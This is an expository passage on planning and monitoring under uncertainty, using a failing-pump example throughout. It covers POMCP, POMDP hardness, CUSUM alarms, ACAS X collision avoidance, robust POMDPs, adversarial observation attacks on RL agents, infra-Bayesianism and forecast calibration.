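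Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP), which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, plans only for the agent's current belief, represented by a set of possible states called particles. It draws one of these states, simulates a sequence of actions and readings from it, and records the total reward in a tree whose branches are histories. It repeats this thousands of times, mostly choosing actions that have done well but sometimes trying others. The agent then takes the action with the best average, receives a real reading and moves to the matching branch of the tree. The simulated states that reached this branch become the new particles. The method needs only a simulator, so it can handle problems with far too many states for an exact belief update.

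With enough simulations, POMCP finds the best action, but in limited time it tends to neglect gathering information. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) explains that gathering information delays the task's reward, and the benefit appears only if POMCP happens to simulate the right actions afterward. Until then, gathering information has a low estimated value, so POMCP rarely tries it again.

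The tree also grows fast. Three actions and two readings give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, histories of ten steps. Ignoring the readings would leave only 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Laouar and colleagues' planner decides at each point in the tree whether to branch on the readings, and ignores them where the loss in value is below a set fraction. They prove that the total loss is at most proportional to that fraction. The planner did better than the methods they compared it with on several standard problems because it used the saved computation to look further ahead.

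### How hard the general problem is

Probably no solver can be both fast and reliable on every POMDP. In 1987 Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding an optimal policy over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists believe that some of those problems have no fast algorithm. Golowich and colleagues explain that later work showed that even getting within a fixed distance of the best value is PSPACE-hard.

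With an infinite horizon and discounting, whether any policy achieves at least a given value is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Approximation is still possible because discounting gives rewards in the distant future almost no weight. A planner can ignore everything after a distant enough step and lose very little, but it still has to solve the resulting finite-horizon problem.

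Golowich and colleagues noticed that a simple version of the 1987 proof uses problems in which the agent receives no information about the state at all. They asked what happens when every reading is at least somewhat informative. Their condition is that for any two beliefs b and b′, the resulting probabilities of the readings differ by at least a fixed fraction g of the difference between the beliefs:

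‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ g ‖b − b′‖₁

O is the table that gives the probability of each reading in each state, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. For the pump's sensor, g is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has g = 0.5.

Under this condition an agent's early errors fade quickly, so a policy that uses only a short window of recent actions and readings is nearly optimal. For S states, H steps and a permitted loss of ε, the window needs to grow only with the logarithm of SH/ε. A planner can search these policies in quasipolynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. Golowich and colleagues also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time method exists.

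The stronger condition is that different mixtures of states produce different readings on average, which is more than requiring every two individual states to do so. Suppose a machine has two valves, and each sensor reading identifies one at random and gives its position. Any two combinations of valve positions give different readings on average, but an even mixture of "both open" and "both closed" gives the same readings as an even mixture of the two combinations with one valve open. Planning is still hard if only individual states are distinguishable in this way. The pump with a possibly stuck sensor also fails the stronger condition, because a sound pump and a failing one give identical readings when the sensor is stuck.

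A second way around the hardness results is to require the system to reveal its state from time to time. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) studies whether an agent can achieve a goal with probability 1, rather than how to minimize its expected loss. For POMDPs in general, this question is undecidable when the goal is to avoid a dangerous state forever from some point on. It becomes decidable, though deciding it can take exponential time, if the agent is certain to learn the exact state infinitely often whatever it does, as when the system occasionally resets in a way the agent can see.

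In that case the agent can ignore the probabilities and keep only a list of the states that are still possible. Uncertainty cannot build up forever, because each revelation cuts the list to one state. This simplification fails for some more complex goals. Compulsory inspections at regular intervals would meet the requirement, but optional ones would not, because the pump's agent could decline every time.

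### When to raise an alarm

Many monitors can't inspect or repair anything and only decide when to raise an alarm. This is a stopping problem, and quickest change detection supplies the theory. Let ν be the step at which the system changes and T the step at which the monitor raises the alarm. Shiryaev chose T to minimize

Pr(T < ν) + λ E[(T − ν)⁺]

The first term is the probability of a false alarm. The second is the average delay, counted as zero if the alarm comes early, and λ is the penalty for each step of delay.

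If the chance of a change is the same at every step, as it is for the pump, the best rule is to raise the alarm when the belief that the change has happened reaches a threshold. Halme and Koivunen note that a threshold of 1 − α keeps the probability of a false alarm within α. When the alarm sounds, the belief is at least 1 − α, so the chance that nothing has changed is at most α. For α = 5%, three warnings at the start of the pump's run trigger the alarm, because the belief is 0.78 after the second and 0.97 after the third. The belief overshoots 0.95, so the threshold is slightly stricter than necessary. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), if the designer tunes the threshold so that the false-alarm probability is exactly α, no other rule within that limit has a shorter average delay.

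Shiryaev's rule requires a probability for the time of the change. If the designer has none, the probability of a false alarm is not well defined, as *Quickest Change Detection* points out, and the usual measure is the average time until a false alarm. The standard method is then the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up the weight of evidence but never lets the total fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log Λₙ)

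Λₙ is the likelihood ratio of the latest reading. The monitor raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold. The reset at zero serves the same purpose as the floor under the log odds in the Bayes filter. In the limit of rare false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case detection delay over all possible times of the change.

For the pump, a "warning" adds one unit of 9.5 decibans to W and a "normal" subtracts one, but W never goes below zero. The table shows how the threshold affects a pump that fails once in 10,000 steps on average, much less often than the one in the main example. Each alarm leads to an inspection, which costs 3, and each step of delay costs 50.

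| Threshold, in units | Average readings before a false alarm | Average readings to detect a failure | Share of alarms that are false | Cost of false alarms and delay, per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 99.9% | 3,006 |
| 2 | 110 | 2.3 | 99% | 340 |
| 3 | 1,020 | 3.6 | 91% | 159 |
| 4 | 9,220 | 4.8 | 52% | 195 |
| 5 | 83,030 | 6.1 | 11% | 255 |

Each extra unit of threshold makes false alarms about nine times rarer and adds only about 1.25 readings of delay. Delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, and it grows more slowly when the readings are more informative. This tradeoff assumes that the sensor's errors are independent from one step to the next. A stuck sensor repeats the same error, so it can eventually cross any threshold.

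The table also shows the effect of the base rate, the frequency of real failures. At a threshold of 3, a sound pump gives a false alarm about once in 1,000 steps. A typical failure comes after 10,000 steps, so about ten false alarms precede it, and ten of every eleven alarms are false. With the same sensor, this share would be lower if failures were more frequent.

A good threshold can still produce mostly false alarms. With these costs, a threshold of 3 is the cheapest even though 91% of its alarms are false, because an unnecessary inspection costs much less than a step of delay. If each alarm triggered an overhaul instead of an inspection, a higher threshold would be better. The calculation also depends on people continuing to respond to alarms after finding that most are false.

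*On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) gives a reason to prefer the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure to CUSUM, a close relative, when changes are rare and a second check filters out false alarms. CUSUM uses the likelihood ratio for the most likely time of the change, while Shiryaev-Roberts adds up the ratios for all possible times. Shiryaev-Roberts has the shortest average delay when a real change comes after a long series of false alarms. The paper's examples include radar tracking and network intrusion detection, where another program discards the false detections.

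### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS uses a large set of hand-written rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision. It also describes ACAS X, a successor that replaces the rules with a calculated policy.

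Its designers first set up a fully observed decision process with as many as 10 million states describing the positions and velocities of the two aircraft. A near collision carries a very large penalty and an alert a small one. Reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb or descent adds further penalties. A computer works backward from the moment of possible collision to find the expected penalty for every action in every state. In the 2012 version, this took about ten minutes and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system updates its probability distribution over the states every second and uses it to look up the best action in the table.

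This combination of a fully observed solution and a belief is called QMDP, and *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, in those terms. QMDP's weakness matters less here than it would for the pump, because new measurements arrive automatically every second. If the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is enough time, the policy may still delay an alert until it is clearer which one will end up higher. This avoids some unnecessary alerts and some instructions that it would later have to reverse. Kraske and colleagues add that the designers used an approximate observation model, so the policy needs testing with other models before use.

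In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X had a 47% lower collision risk than TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. But it gave 38% more alerts on approaches to parallel runways, which its model did not include. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes a larger test of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, using simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours in European airspace.

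| Measure | ACAS Xa compared with the current TCAS |
|---|---|
| Safety benefit when pilots follow instructions | 16% to 24% greater |
| Safety benefit when one pilot ignores them | About 47% greater |
| Instructions to climb, descend or change vertical speed | About 60% fewer |
| Share of very close encounters that trigger an instruction | 85%, compared with 97% |

Issuing fewer alerts therefore did not reduce overall safety. EUROCONTROL found that the aircraft converged very slowly in all the very close encounters without an instruction, and that leaving them out did not harm safety. TCAS did slightly better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

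These figures come from simulations, and airliners do not yet use the system. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) dates the US technical standard for ACAS Xa to February 2020. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that Europe has also approved ACAS Xa but that no one has deployed it. A manufacturer told AIN that ACAS Xa may not enter use until 2035 to 2040 under present rules. The company plans to certify ACAS Xu in 2027 and a helicopter version around 2029.

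The midair collision near Washington on January 29, 2025, which killed 67 people, shows a drawback of a rule that limits false alarms. According to Wagner's (2026) presentation for the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the airliner's TCAS warned of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. It gave no instruction to climb or descend because TCAS suppresses these instructions below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending, to limit nuisance alerts.

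In simulations of the accident, ACAS Xa gave the traffic warning 8 seconds earlier. It currently has the same altitude limits as TCAS, so it would not have given an instruction either. When investigators lowered the limits to 300 feet in the simulation, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. The Board has recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration study whether lower limits are feasible.

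## Planning when the sensor model is wrong or an adversary picks the readings

Inspecting the pump at every "warning" is the best policy only if the sensor's error rates are correct. A designer may know no more than that the rate of false warnings lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3, and want a policy that does well over the whole range. The robust POMDP describes this problem. It replaces the single transition function or observation model with a set of them. An imaginary opponent called nature picks from the set so as to do the most harm, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case value:

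max over π, min over θ, of E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ | π, θ ]

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is nature's way of choosing and rₜ is the reward at step t.

The same rule can settle a choice between actions when the belief is an interval. After three warnings with a contamination rate of 0.1, the belief that the pump is failing lay between 0.79 and 0.98. The expected cost of an inspection could then be as high as 3 + 20 × 0.98 = 22.6, while an overhaul costs 20 whether or not the pump is failing, so an agent that prepares for the worst overhauls the pump.

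### When nature chooses, and who moves first

The definition doesn't specify whether nature picks a model once or picks again at every step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, whereas wind changes that probability from one moment to the next. In possible intermediate cases, nature can delay a choice but must keep to it once made.

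If the agent can see the state, and the uncertainty about each state-action pair is separate from the uncertainty about the others, the two assumptions give the same value. The agent's best policy then needs no memory, so nature gains nothing by changing its first choice. When the state is hidden, the agent acts on its history, and nature may gain by choosing differently for different histories.

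One of Bovy and colleagues' examples amounts to a game with two machines, P and Q. A coin flip determines which of two signals the agent sees, and the agent then pulls lever a or lever b. After the first signal, the agent is at P with probability 0.9 and otherwise at Q, and after the second it is always at Q.

- At P, lever a pays 200 with probability p, and lever b pays 100 with probability 1 − p.
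- At Q, lever a pays 100 with probability 1 − q, and lever b pays 200 with probability q.

Nature can set *p* and *q* anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Under both assumptions, the agent should pull *a* with probability 1/3 after the first signal, but the best policy after the second signal depends on the assumption.

| Probability of pulling a after the second signal | Guaranteed average if nature chooses once | Guaranteed average if nature chooses after each signal |
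|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 66.7 | 62.7 |
| 0.67 | 65.5 | 65.5 |

At 0.70, a low q lowers the agent's payoff after the first signal by as much as it raises it after the second, so no fixed q reduces the overall payoff. If nature can choose q again, it sets q low after the first signal and high after the second, and the gain no longer offsets the loss.

The order of moves can matter far more. Suppose lever a pays 300 with probability p and lever b pays 300 with probability 1 − p, with p again between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sets p first, the agent can flip a coin between the levers and expect 150. If nature sees which lever the agent has pulled and then sets p to the worst value for that lever, the agent expects only 30 whichever it pulls. A worn sensor resembles the first case, and an intruder who watches the agent's commands before falsifying the next reading resembles the second.

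Bovy and colleagues sorted six earlier papers on robust POMDPs by these assumptions. Four let nature choose anew at each step after seeing the agent's action, and two made it choose once, before the agent. One of the four defined its problem as a single unknown model fixed at the start, but solved it with a method that lets the model change at each step. The meaning of "robust" in a paper on this subject therefore depends on which game the method solves.

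### How much drift a given policy can tolerate

A robust POMDP needs a set of models in advance, and designers often can't say how far a sensor will drift. Kraske and colleagues turn the question around. They take a finished policy and a limit Δ on the acceptable loss of value, and look for the largest drift δ that keeps the loss within the limit:

largest δ such that V(Z₀) − V(Z′) ≤ Δ for every Z′ within δ of Z₀

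Z₀ is the observation model the designer assumed, V is the policy's value under a given model, and "within δ" means no probability in the model changes by more than δ.

The search is over a single number, δ, even though the set of possible models is large. Every model within a small δ is also within any larger one, so the worst-case value never rises as δ grows. A computer can therefore use bisection, repeatedly testing the middle of the range and keeping the half that contains the limit.

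The method also works on the pump, with long-run cost in place of value. Inspecting at every "warning" costs 0.86 per step with the assumed error rates. Inspecting every third step without a sensor costs 2.39, which is a natural limit for the cost of the warning policy. Under that policy, the worst drift always makes a failing pump give fewer warnings and a sound pump give more.

| Drift tested | Worst-case cost per step | Within the limit of 2.39? |
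|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.62 | No |
| 0.25 | 2.01 | Yes |
| 0.375 | 2.71 | No |
| 0.3125 | 2.34 | Yes |
| 0.34375 | 2.52 | No |

The search settles at a drift of about 0.32. With that much drift, a failing pump gives a "warning" on 58% of steps and a sound pump on 42%, so the sensor is little better than chance. An operator who would accept a cost of at most 1.20 could tolerate a drift of about 0.08.

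Kraske and colleagues study two versions of the problem, which match Bovy and colleagues' two assumptions about nature. The drifted probabilities depend only on the state and the action in the "sticky" version, but can also depend on the history in the "non-sticky" version. For the pump, both versions give the same answer because missed failures and false warnings are harmful at every step.

They give different answers for a rover that must decide whether a sandy corridor is safe. Sand with large, smooth grains or small, angular grains will bear the rover's weight, and the other two combinations will trap it. The rover estimates the grains' size, then their texture, and takes a longer route if the corridor seems unsafe.

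Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the corridor is a trap. An error about texture sends the rover into the sand if it got the size right, but keeps it out if it got the size wrong. Say the rover gets the size right 70% of the time, and nature can set the texture error rate anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4. If the same rate must apply in both cases, the worst rate for the rover is 0.4, and it reaches its target with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. If the rates can differ, nature sets 0.4 when the size is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, and the probability falls to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

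Nature has more freedom in the non-sticky version, so that version never allows more drift than the sticky one. A designer can therefore use the non-sticky answer as a safe estimate of the sticky one, and it is easier to compute. Kraske and colleagues represent the policy as a finite-state controller, which has a limited number of memory states, and prove that nature gains nothing by using the full history instead of the controller's current memory state. The computing time then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, while their upper bound for the sticky version is exponential. Their programs handled problems with tens of thousands of states.

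The analysis assumes that drift can change the probability of a reading but can't make a reading possible if the original model rules it out. This matters for safety. In the pump model, an inspection never reports a failing pump as sound, so the calculation above treats inspections as fully reliable, however large δ is. A designer who doubts the inspector has to include some probability of a wrong finding in the original model.

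### An adversary that alters what the agent sees

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which the agent would see the true state s if nobody interfered. An adversary can instead show it any state from a set B(s), usually states close to s. The agent acts on the state it is shown, but what happens next depends on its action and the true state. For example, a car whose position reading is off by two meters may steer into a wall.

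If the agent's policy is fixed, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary decision problem. The adversary sees the true state, its action is the false state it shows the agent, and its reward is the agent's loss. When the number of states is small, standard methods can solve this problem exactly.

Finding the best policy is harder, and Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no best policy among those that use only the current observation. Their example has three states, pictured here as rooms in a ring. At each step the agent stays or moves to the next room, and it earns 1 if it leaves room 1 or stays in room 2 or 3. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 in total. The adversary can make any room look like any other.

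| Policy | Value from room 1 | Value from room 2 | Value from room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave room 1, stay in rooms 2 and 3; no adversary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy with the adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The ordinary best policy gets no reward, because the adversary can make every action the wrong one. The last four policies don't use the observations, so the adversary can't affect them.

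A best policy would have to match or beat every other policy from every room. To get 100 from rooms 2 and 3, the agent must always stay there. The adversary can make those rooms look like room 1, so the agent must also stay when it sees room 1. But then an agent that starts in room 1 never leaves and gets 0, which is less than it would get by choosing its action with a coin flip. The example also shows that randomizing can help, though it is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process.

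The result changes if the agent has memory and knows which room it starts in. It can then ignore the readings and keep track of its own moves, leaving room 1 if it starts there and then staying put. This earns 100 from every starting room. The agent's belief combines its knowledge of how the world works with its record of what it has done. The adversary controls the readings, but it can't change either of these.

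Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, give an example where the readings are still of some use. An agent on a grid has to reach a target and avoid traps, and the adversary can shift its apparent position by one square. The policy that is best without interference keeps walking into a trap, but a policy that uses the history reaches the target against the same adversary.

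Methods for POMDPs apply once the adversary's behavior is fixed, because that behavior is then an observation model and the agent can update its belief in the usual way. But a real adversary may change its behavior in response to the agent's new policy. A belief that relies on one adversary's behavior can also mislead the agent when it meets another.

### Training agents to withstand false observations

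For large problems, researchers train neural networks to choose actions, but small changes to a network's input can greatly alter its output. One remedy is adversarial training, which trains the agent on falsified observations. Zhang and colleagues compared this with their own method, which penalizes the network during training if an allowed change to the observation would change its action.

The penalty follows from a theorem. The most that the worst adversary can take from a policy is α times the largest change it can cause in the policy's action probabilities, where

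α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest possible reward)

Total variation distance measures the change in action probabilities, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. The bound is a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, although an agent can never lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if no allowed change to the observation shifts the action probabilities by more than about 0.005. It is still useful for identifying that shift as the quantity to penalize.

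The table gives average scores, first without interference and then under the most damaging attack tested. The first three tasks are simulated walking robots. The others are Atari games in which the adversary could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. In adversarial training, half of the observations were falsified. The last column shows the more robust of two versions of the penalty.

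| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 10 / −21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

Adversarial training did worse than no defense on the robots, even when nothing was attacking them, and it gave no protection in the games. The penalty helped on every task, though the Hopper and Walker2d agents still lost at least half their score under attack.

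An agent's score under attack reflects only the attacks that were tested. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary by trial and error against a fixed agent, and it did much more damage than the earlier attacks. In two robot tasks, the earlier attacks had made ordinary agents stop, while the learned adversary made them walk the wrong way. It also lowered the scores of agents trained with the penalty, so the table's right-hand figures for the robots are probably too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues then trained agents and adversaries in alternation, so that the agent always practiced against a strong opponent. This worked better than the earlier adversarial training, and networks with memory were more robust than those without. The failure in the table therefore seems partly due to weak practice opponents and a lack of memory, and does not show that adversarial training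 fails in general.

For some networks, a computer can prove that no allowed change to the observation would alter the chosen action, which covers even untested attacks. In the 2020 experiments, this proof succeeded for every action in Pong and Freeway, 98% of actions in BankHeist and 48% in RoadRunner. A proof for every action in a game means that no adversary within the limit can change the score, but it doesn't cover larger changes to the observation.

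Other defenses use beliefs directly. Sun and Zheng's pessimistic Q-learning uses the history to narrow down which true states are possible given a reading, then takes the action whose worst value over those states is highest. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham instead train the agent to reduce what they call adversarial counterfactual error, the value lost by acting on a false observation. The error is weighted by the agent's beliefs about the true state, so unlikely states count for less.

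### The case for and against assuming the worst

The main argument for worst-case planning is that it needs no probabilities for the corruption. A Bayesian agent can allow only for faults that someone has foreseen, and an intruder will not corrupt readings at the estimated rate. A worst-case guarantee covers every corruption in the assumed set, including ones nobody has described individually.

The pessimistic method can make an agent far too cautious. Suppose the pump's agent keeps only a list of possible conditions, without probabilities. The pump may always have just begun to fail, so "failing" is always on the list. In the worst case, continuing costs 50, an inspection 23 and an overhaul 20, so the agent overhauls the pump at every step. It pays 20 each time, when it could have paid 0.86. The method therefore needs the history to shorten its list.

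The answer also depends on the set the designer picks, and the worst-case rule does not specify what rate of false readings that set should allow. Suppose the agent looks one step ahead and inspects when its highest possible belief in failure reaches 10%. If at most one reading in ten can be false, a long run of "normal" readings keeps that belief at about 0.6%, and the agent leaves the pump alone. If four in ten can be false, the belief passes 10% at the twelfth "normal" reading in a row, and the agent inspects the pump without having seen a warning. At a rate of 4/9, the readings can become worthless, so no policy can guarantee a cost below 2.39, the cost for an agent with no sensor.

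In practice, the effect of robustness on the normal score varies. The penalty lowered the score from 34 to 30 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 1,235 in BankHeist, but raised it on all three robots, perhaps because it also made learning more stable. These sets contained only small changes to the input. The pump's agent loses performance because its set contains completely false readings.

A planner can combine the two approaches, using probabilities for faults whose frequency is known from past records, such as stuck sensors, and worst-case reasoning for the rest.

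### Infra-Bayesian decision theory

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is a response to a weakness of Bayesian learning. The usual guarantees assume that the true world is one of the agent's hypotheses, but the world is too complicated for any agent to describe completely. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a set of probability distributions. It can specify what the agent knows, such as how pumps fail, and leave the rest open, such as what an intruder will do.

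If hypothesis i is the set Θᵢ and has prior weight ζᵢ, the agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

Σᵢ ζᵢ min over μ in Θᵢ of E[U | μ, π]

where U is utility. The agent averages over hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, and assumes the worst within each one. If every set contains a single distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. If there is only one hypothesis, it is the rule for robust POMDPs.

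Suppose the pump's agent gives a weight of 0.9 to "the sensor works as specified" and 0.1 to "the readings may be anything". Inspections are still reliable. The table shows the long-run cost per step of three policies.

| Policy | Sensor works | Readings may be anything (worst case) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect at every "warning" | 0.86 | 50 | 5.78 |
| Ignore the sensor, inspect every third step | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
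| Inspect at every "warning" and at least every tenth step | 1.00 | 10.5 | 1.95 |

An agent that trusted the sensor would choose the first policy, and one that considered only the worst case would choose the second. The weighted rule selects the third, which uses the sensor but limits how long a false "normal" can hide a failure. The third policy's worst case is a sensor that gives warnings only while the pump is sound.

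If the agent updated on new readings by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in a set and then assumed the worst, it could reject a plan that it had rightly chosen at the start. To prevent this, the theory attaches a scale factor and a constant to each distribution. The scale factor records how well the distribution predicted the readings so far, and the constant records the utility expected in the situations that did not arise.

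The theory also has learning guarantees that bound the agent's regret, which is the gap between its total reward and the total that the best policy could guarantee if the agent knew from the start which hypothesis was correct. In 2024 Kosoy proved a bound for a class of repeated choices in which each outcome's distribution can be any member of an unknown set that depends on the agent's action. The bound grows roughly as √N over N rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in 2025 to a much wider class of problems, including reinforcement learning with a finite number of visible states, but they did not address how to compute the policies efficiently.

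These guarantees require only that one of the agent's sets contain the truth, a much weaker condition than having the exact truth as a hypothesis. But the agent is guaranteed only the worst-case value for that set. If the only correct hypothesis about the pump is that the readings may be anything, the guarantee is a cost of 2.39 per step, however well the sensor works.

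## What calibrated confidence is and how it is measured

Every rule for acting on a belief depends on the belief matching how often things happen. When the pump's agent plans one step ahead, it inspects once its belief in failure passes 0.10. That threshold is right only if about one in ten of the pumps it gives a 0.10 probability of failure are failing. Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. A forecaster (any person or program that states probabilities) is calibrated if, for every probability p it states, the event happens in a fraction p of those cases.

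A calibrated forecaster may still be uninformative. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster states 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while another states 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The same problem arises whenever a forecaster always states the base rate. Conversely, a forecaster who states 75% before wet days and 25% before dry days is not calibrated, but a listener who noticed the pattern could predict the weather perfectly.

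### Scores that reward honest reports

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q, so the forecaster does best by stating what it believes.

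The logarithmic score gives a forecast of p a penalty of −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. If the forecaster believes the event has probability q, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, so the forecaster again minimises the expected penalty by reporting q. Statisticians call such scores strictly proper. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) describes a general way to construct them from a convex function and its tangent at p. The penalty is the gap between the function and the tangent at the actual outcome. The function p² gives the Brier score, and negative entropy gives the logarithmic score.

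Some natural-looking scores reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. If the penalty is |p − y|, the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.14 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.14 but only 0.14 for reporting 0. Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*, explain that this score elicits the median of the outcome, which is 0 for an unlikely event.

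Of the two proper scores, the logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily. After twenty "normal" readings, the ordinary filter put the probability of failure at 0.00255, and the agent that allowed for a stuck sensor put it at 0.14. If the pump is in fact failing, their Brier penalties are 0.995 and 0.74 respectively, and their logarithmic penalties are 6.0 and 2.0. A forecast of exactly 0 would receive a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

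### Ten forecasts

Suppose an agent makes forecasts for ten pumps, and inspections then reveal which ones are failing.

| Forecast | Pumps | Failing | Share failing | Squared gap between forecast and share | Variance within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The Brier score is 0.22. Foster and Hart use a standard decomposition of it into a calibration score (the average squared gap) and a refinement score (the average variance within the groups). Here the calibration score is 0.02 and the refinement score is 0.20. The two always add up to the Brier score because, within each group, the mean squared distance from the forecast to the outcomes equals the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance from the forecast to their average.

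A forecaster who stated the base rate of 0.4 for all ten pumps would have a perfect calibration score of 0 and a refinement score of 0.24. This forecaster would still have a worse Brier score than the agent, whose forecasts separate the riskier pumps from the safer ones. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

Changing the agent's forecast of 0.8 to 0.6 would remove the calibration score and leave the refinement score unchanged. That correction requires knowing the outcomes, but Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can do nearly as well using only past outcomes. Their method replaces each forecast with how often the event occurred on earlier occasions when the original forecaster gave the same number. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration score, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

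### Expected calibration error and its faults

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. For the ten pumps, the ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) points out that tiny changes in the forecasts can make the ECE jump. If it rains on half the days and the forecaster always states 0.5, the ECE is zero. If the forecaster adds a different tiny amount to each forecast, every day becomes its own group with a single outcome, 0 or 1. That outcome is about 0.5 away from the forecast, so the ECE rises to about 0.5.

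Analysts usually measure calibration by sorting forecasts into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.8, and comparing the average forecast in each bin with how often the events happen. But errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a forecaster states 0.6 for events that happen 80% of the time and, equally often, 0.8 for events that happen 60% of the time. The bin's average forecast and the frequency of its events are both 0.7, so the binned expected calibration error (ECE) is zero even though every forecast is off by 0.2.

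Small samples cause the opposite problem. If the true probabilities for the ten pumps were 0.2 and 0.8, chance alone would produce an average ECE of 0.13. That is more than the 0.10 in the example, so those ten results are no evidence of miscalibration. With 500 pumps in each group, the average would be about 0.014. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a calibrated forecaster would get from the same number of cases.

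The smooth calibration error avoids both the jumps and the arbitrary bins. It is the largest value of

Σ f(pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ)

over all functions f that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1 in either direction. Nearby forecasts get nearly equal weights, so a tiny change in the forecasts barely changes the result.

### The filter's calibration depends on its model

A Bayes filter with a correct model is calibrated. Its belief is the probability of failure given the readings, so among pumps whose readings lead to a belief b, a fraction b are failing on average. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, from the documentation for the Bayesian statistics program Stan, describes the same property for estimated quantities. If the true values and the data both come from the model, 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time.

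The ordinary filter's model leaves out stuck sensors. If 5% of 10,000 pumps have a stuck sensor, about 1,260 pumps will give only "normal" readings for twenty steps. The filter's probabilities imply that about three of these pumps are failing, but about 175 (14%) are.

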